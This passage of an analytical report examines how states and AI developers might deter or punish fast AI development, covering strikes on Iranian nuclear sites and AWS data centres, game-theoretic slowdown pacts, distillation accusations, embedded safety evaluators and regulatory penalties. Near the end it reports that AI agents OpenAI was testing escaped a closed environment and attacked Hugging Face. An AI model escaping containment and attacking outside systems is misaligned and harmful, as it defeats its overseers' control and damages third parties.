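Attacks have not forced Iran into a deal either. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that American intelligence analysts judged in July 2026 that continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position. Part of the reason may be that Iran has only weak assurances that negotiating would spare it from attack. American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 26 February, and the war began two days later. Iran now refuses to let inspectors into the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended and its other conditions are met.

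### What other governments might learn

The attacks may have discouraged other countries from starting nuclear programmes. The strategist Matthew Kroenig argued after the 2025 strikes that leaders must now expect such a programme to end in a devastating confrontation with the United States. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* disputes this. CNAS's *What's Making Some Countries Daydream About Nukes Again?* (2025) warns that the bombing could have the opposite effect, and that most countries that might seek nuclear weapons are American allies and partners. Countries often take years to make such decisions and more years to reveal them, so it is too early to tell which prediction is more accurate.

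A more immediate danger is that governments will decide it is unsafe to cooperate with inspectors. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The June 2025 attack came a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The timing doesn't show that the agency helped the attackers, and Iran had been obstructing inspectors for years. But a country asked to register its AI chips might reasonably worry that the register would be used to choose targets.

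India and Pakistan partly addressed this problem in 1988 by agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. A compute agreement could similarly protect declared data centres that pass inspection and leave only undeclared or forbidden ones exposed to attack. Governments might break this promise in a war, but it would give them a reason to declare their sites.

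### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, also during the war with Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, citing the Uptime Institute, describes this as the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider. Amazon said in a notice that the strikes had damaged buildings and cut off power (quoted in The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026). In some places, the water used to fight fires did further damage.

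AWS divides each of its regions into zones with separate power and cooling, so customers can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes shut down two of the three zones in the UAE at once, more than this design could withstand. Delivery and payment companies reported disruption, as did several large banks, though The National found it unclear whether the strikes had caused the banks' problems.

The damage was much worse than it first seemed. Amazon at first estimated that restoring power and connections would take at least a day. In April the war disrupted a second zone in Bahrain and took the whole region offline. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and would have no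 more news on Bahrain until early 2027.

Most customers in both regions had moved elsewhere by the time the losses became permanent. The strikes therefore disabled the buildings for much longer than they stopped the customers' work.

Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli military campaign, and its Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there. Amazon declined to comment. An American military contractor told the news site DefenseScoop that the government keeps its classified work in dedicated facilities in the United States, although the strikes might have affected less sensitive data. If he is right, much of the harm fell on businesses in two countries that hosted Amazon's data centres.

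These attacks provide almost no evidence about whether threats can deter a training run, because Iran did not accuse Amazon of misusing compute or ask it to stop training a model. The strikes show that a country without a leading AI industry can destroy data centres belonging to one of the world's richest companies. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that such buildings are easy targets, at least for a state already at war. It is less clear how long they will remain easy targets. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres, which Hendrycks and Khoja expected to be difficult because of the heat.

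The Express Tribune's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program* reports that Iranian state television called a wartime strike on Dimona, an Israeli town with a nuclear facility, a response to an attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear site. A state that bombed a rival's data centre should expect the rival to consider the attacker's data centres fair targets. The United States has more to lose from such an exchange than most countries because it has so many data centres.

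### Reactors and data centres compared

The nuclear cases are useful evidence about compute only where the targets are alike. The entries below are rough judgements.

| | Nuclear sites | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reactors are hard to hide, but enrichment plants can go underground | Large sites are easy to find, but nobody can see from outside what they compute |
| Replaceability | Years for a reactor, less for a country that makes its own equipment | Days or weeks if other chips are available, perhaps years if suppliers refuse to sell more |
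| Dispersal | A reactor must stay whole, but centrifuges can be spread out | Developers can split training among several sites, with some loss of speed |
| Civilian use | Electricity, medicine and research, but often at separate sites | The same building may serve banks, shops and a forbidden run |
| What survives an attack | Knowledge and perhaps enriched material | Knowledge and any copy of the model stored elsewhere |

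The length of the delay probably depends most on how easily the developer can replace the lost chips. Suppose an attacker destroys a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents halfway through a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would have taken 29 days. If the developer has a recent copy of the model and 50,000 chips elsewhere, it can complete the second half in 29 days, about two weeks later than planned, plus the time it takes to move the work. If it has only 10,000 other chips, the second half takes 145 days, and the strike delays it by more than four months. An attack on a data centre is therefore much more useful against a country that can't get more chips. By Braut-Hegghammer's reasoning, a state that imports all its chips would be in something like Syria's position, while one with its own chip factories would be closer to Iran's.

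A finished model is also harder to destroy than enriched uranium. Attackers who lost track of Iran's 440.9 kg of enriched uranium know that no more than that is missing, but they could not know the maximum number of copies of a model. Bombing the data centre after the training run would only limit how many people could use the model at once.

Attacking a data centre does more harm when civilians also rely on it. Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor did not destroy civilian records, but a forbidden AI run on rented chips might share a building with a hospital's files, in a country whose government knew nothing about the run. Attackers could spare the site's other customers by cutting power to only the chips used for the run or by sabotaging the run through its software, but the company that owns the site could do either more easily than a foreign air force could.

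Developers can also prepare for a second attack more easily than reactor builders can. After one strike, a government could spread 100,000 chips across ten or more sites, each with 10,000 chips or fewer, which is near or below the smallest size that satellites reliably detect. Spies might discover the network through the links between the sites. But the attacker would have to find and hit most of the sites to stop the run, and it might have lost its inspectors after the first strike.

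## Disputes and penalties among AI developers

A developer that catches a competitor breaking a contract or promise about compute can cut off its access to models or rented chips, sue it, publish the evidence, or drop a limit both had been observing. Companies have used some of these penalties in disputes over copied models. No company is known to have punished another for a secret training run, so the argument about pacts to slow development rests on game theory. The evidence on regulators consists mainly of statutes and one undecided lawsuit.

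### Accusations of copying

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three allegedly used Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones, but Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and considers the accounts a breach of its terms of service.

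Distillation is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, and Anthropic argues that it therefore undermines chip export controls. The company supports those controls and competes with the firms it accused, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms. Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attribution but did not publish the logs. TechInformed reported that none of the three firms had responded publicly to the accusations.

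The main penalty was public exposure. Anthropic also shared technical evidence with other developers, cloud providers and authorities, and tightened its checks on new accounts, but announced no lawsuit. Banning accounts was a weak punishment because resellers replaced them, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once. Fraudulent accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so losing one made little difference. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, which was early enough to interfere. But when Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

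OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025. If both accusations are true, a year of bad publicity did not deter DeepSeek. A ban would hurt more if every major provider enforced it, so providers have good reason to share evidence about the culprits.

### Penalties and commercial cut-offs

Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and comparisons between models. The penalty also inconvenienced a competitor.

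OpenAI's decision to stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular programming tool, was mostly a response to a change of ownership rather than a penalty. Shah and Kalia, writing for Reuters, report that SpaceX agreed to buy the company behind Cursor for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced the decision and proposed 12 November as the final date for supply. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, so OpenAI did not have to prove a violation.

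OpenAI accused Elon Musk's other companies of violations, but it did not accuse Cursor of anything and praised its team. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since it sells a rival programming tool, Codex. The consultancy IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the decision as turning access to models into a means of competing. It adds that programmers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

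A commercial cut-off like this gives no assurance to companies that comply, since Cursor's good conduct did not protect it after SpaceX bought it. If developers expect competitors to cut them off whenever it is profitable, they have less reason to follow the terms while they have access.

A company that rents out chips can do more harm to a customer than one that sells access to a model, because it can stop the customer's training run immediately. Some developers depend on a competitor for chips. Anthropic, for example, has a compute partnership with SpaceX, which owns xAI.

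### A slowdown as a repeated game

Dropping the shared restraint is the only penalty that every party to a pact can impose without a court. Suppose two developers agree to slow down, and in each period each chooses whether to hold back or race. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. If they play only once, both will race, because racing scores higher whatever the other does.

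Repeated interaction can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose each developer holds back until the other cheats, then races forever, and values each period at a fraction δ of the one before. Complying is worth 3 in every period, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later period, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Neither developer gains by cheating if δ is at least 0.5. If the first period of cheating is worth 21 instead of 5, because a short lead might bring market dominance, δ must be at least 0.9.

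The fraction δ reflects both the developer's patience and the chance that the pact will still matter next period. A developer might value next quarter's profits at 95 per cent of today's but see a 10 per cent chance that an outsider will overtake both parties by then, ending the game. Its δ is then about 0.86, high enough for it to resist a gain of 5 from breaking the pact but not a gain of 21. A developer that expects its next model to settle the race for good has no later rounds to worry about, so this kind of punishment cannot deter it.

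Slow detection also makes restraint harder to sustain. If each period is a month and a breach stays hidden for six months, the monthly discount factor δ must be at least 0.89 instead of 0.5. If the gain from the breach is 21, δ must be at least 0.98.

### Punishment when nobody has cheated

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a harder version of this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). The firms in their model limit production to keep prices high, but each sees only the market price, not what the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm cheated or that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree that whenever the price falls below a certain level, they will all produce more for a fixed time and then limit production again.

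In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand triggers every price war. The firms know this, but they still start price wars because cheating would become profitable if they didn't punish low prices.

The same thing can happen in a pact between AI developers. The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and δ is 0.9. In each period a monitor raises an alarm with probability d = 0.7 if one developer is cheating and with a lower probability a if neither is. After an alarm, both race for T periods. With these payoffs, neither developer gains by cheating if 1 − δ is at most δ(d − 2a)(1 − δ^T).

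| Chance of a false alarm per period | Shortest punishment that deters | Share of time spent racing, though nobody cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 periods | 9% |
| 10% | 3 periods | 23% |
| 20% | 5 periods | 50% |
| 30% | None is long enough | – |

False alarms enter the formula in two ways. As in the earlier inspection example, they narrow the gap in risk between cheating and complying. They also make the pact less valuable and so less worth protecting.

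AI developers would have very noisy signals of each other's compute use. An unexpectedly good model might come from a secret training run or from a better algorithm, and a large chip order might be for serving customers rather than training. Racing is also a worse punishment than the price wars in Green and Porter's model, because firms can return to their old prices after a price war, but developers will keep what they discovered during three periods of racing. A pact might work better if each party deposited money that it would forfeit after an alarm. This would still punish some innocent developers, but it would not speed up the research that the pact was meant to slow.

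A recent study of Anthropic's pace suggests that the measurement would be difficult. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even with this access, the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the increase to AI systems doing research, so a competitor that saw only the faster progress could easily mistake it for a breach. Anthropic also removed much of the detail before publication, partly to keep competitors from copying its methods, so evidence detailed enough to reassure a competitor may also help it catch up.

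### What became of the September pledges

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace and promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Such evaluators could, in principle, give competitors a much clearer signal than product launches do.

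Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against giving the job to anyone who has other significant business with the developer.

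OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have different tasks:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models undermine human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises its right to explain publicly what limited its work.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
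- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors have less access than an employee would. They cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, and Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything substantial with staff OpenAI has not approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the control OpenAI keeps under this arrangement.

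For an agreement on the pace of AI development, what the assessors study matters even more than their access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of them involves checking whether OpenAI keeps its own commitments. The assessors' published tasks also don't include measuring how fast OpenAI is developing new models. A competitor deciding whether to hold back would therefore learn little from the assessors.

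Employees might notice a breach first, but they may now be more cautious. OpenAI fired three people in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a republished CNBC story.

Anthropic's postponement of its next large training run is still the clearest step toward slowing AI development. Anthropic acted alone, and no joint pact has followed. An unconditional delay may encourage others to do the same, but it doesn't threaten a competitor that keeps going.

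### The antitrust obstacle

American law might regard a pact to slow AI development as a cartel, like the one Green and Porter described. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and that when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the deal without considering the reasons for it. A joint pause could count as such a deal. Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might not accept safety as one. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

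The legal risk to developers depends on how a pause is arranged. A company that pauses on its own under public pressure has made no agreement, so it faces little risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor, which would test models and tell developers when to pause, are riskier than that but easier to defend than a formal pact. Felstead points out that the monitoring and penalties for defection that a pact needs to work also help prove that an illegal agreement exists. Companies that lose such a case can owe three times the damage they caused.

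Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could explain when they would tolerate cooperation on safety. A statute requiring developers to stop at certain capability levels would largely remove the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. It would also let a regulator fine violators, so competitors would not have to punish them by racing.

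### What regulators can impose

Existing laws do not limit the pace of training, but they do punish some concealment.

| Law | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of annual global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From January 2027 |

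Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission can fine developers that breach their duties, give it misleading information or refuse it access to a model. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. If the company kept its gain even when punished, and the chance of punishment was 21 per cent, as in an earlier example, that fine would deter a violation worth up to €126 million. Illinois has also legislated on advanced AI, in SB 315.

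The American penalties are tiny by comparison. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour and the training rate assumed throughout, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 1 per cent of the training cost. However, SB 53 also penalises large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. If a developer included a promise to pause in its framework, the state could enforce that promise, at least until the developer published a revised version.

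No regulator appears to have fined a developer under any of these laws by early December 2026. The closest case is a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, lost control of its agents more than 80 times and obstructed the state's investigation. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

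In its suit against OpenAI, California is relying on its general laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. It wants $2,500 for each violation, according to Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $200,000, although courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation. The state's other demands could hurt OpenAI much more. It wants a judge to make the company change its practices and surrender profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

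The federal government has relied mainly on companies' promises, although the FTC has opened an investigation of the industry. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to outside assessments of their safety controls. OpenAI presents its November agreements as partly fulfilling the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would be embarrassed but not fined. But the California suit also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. If the state wins on that point, a company that secretly breaks the accord while publicly claiming to honour it might face a lawsuit over that claim.
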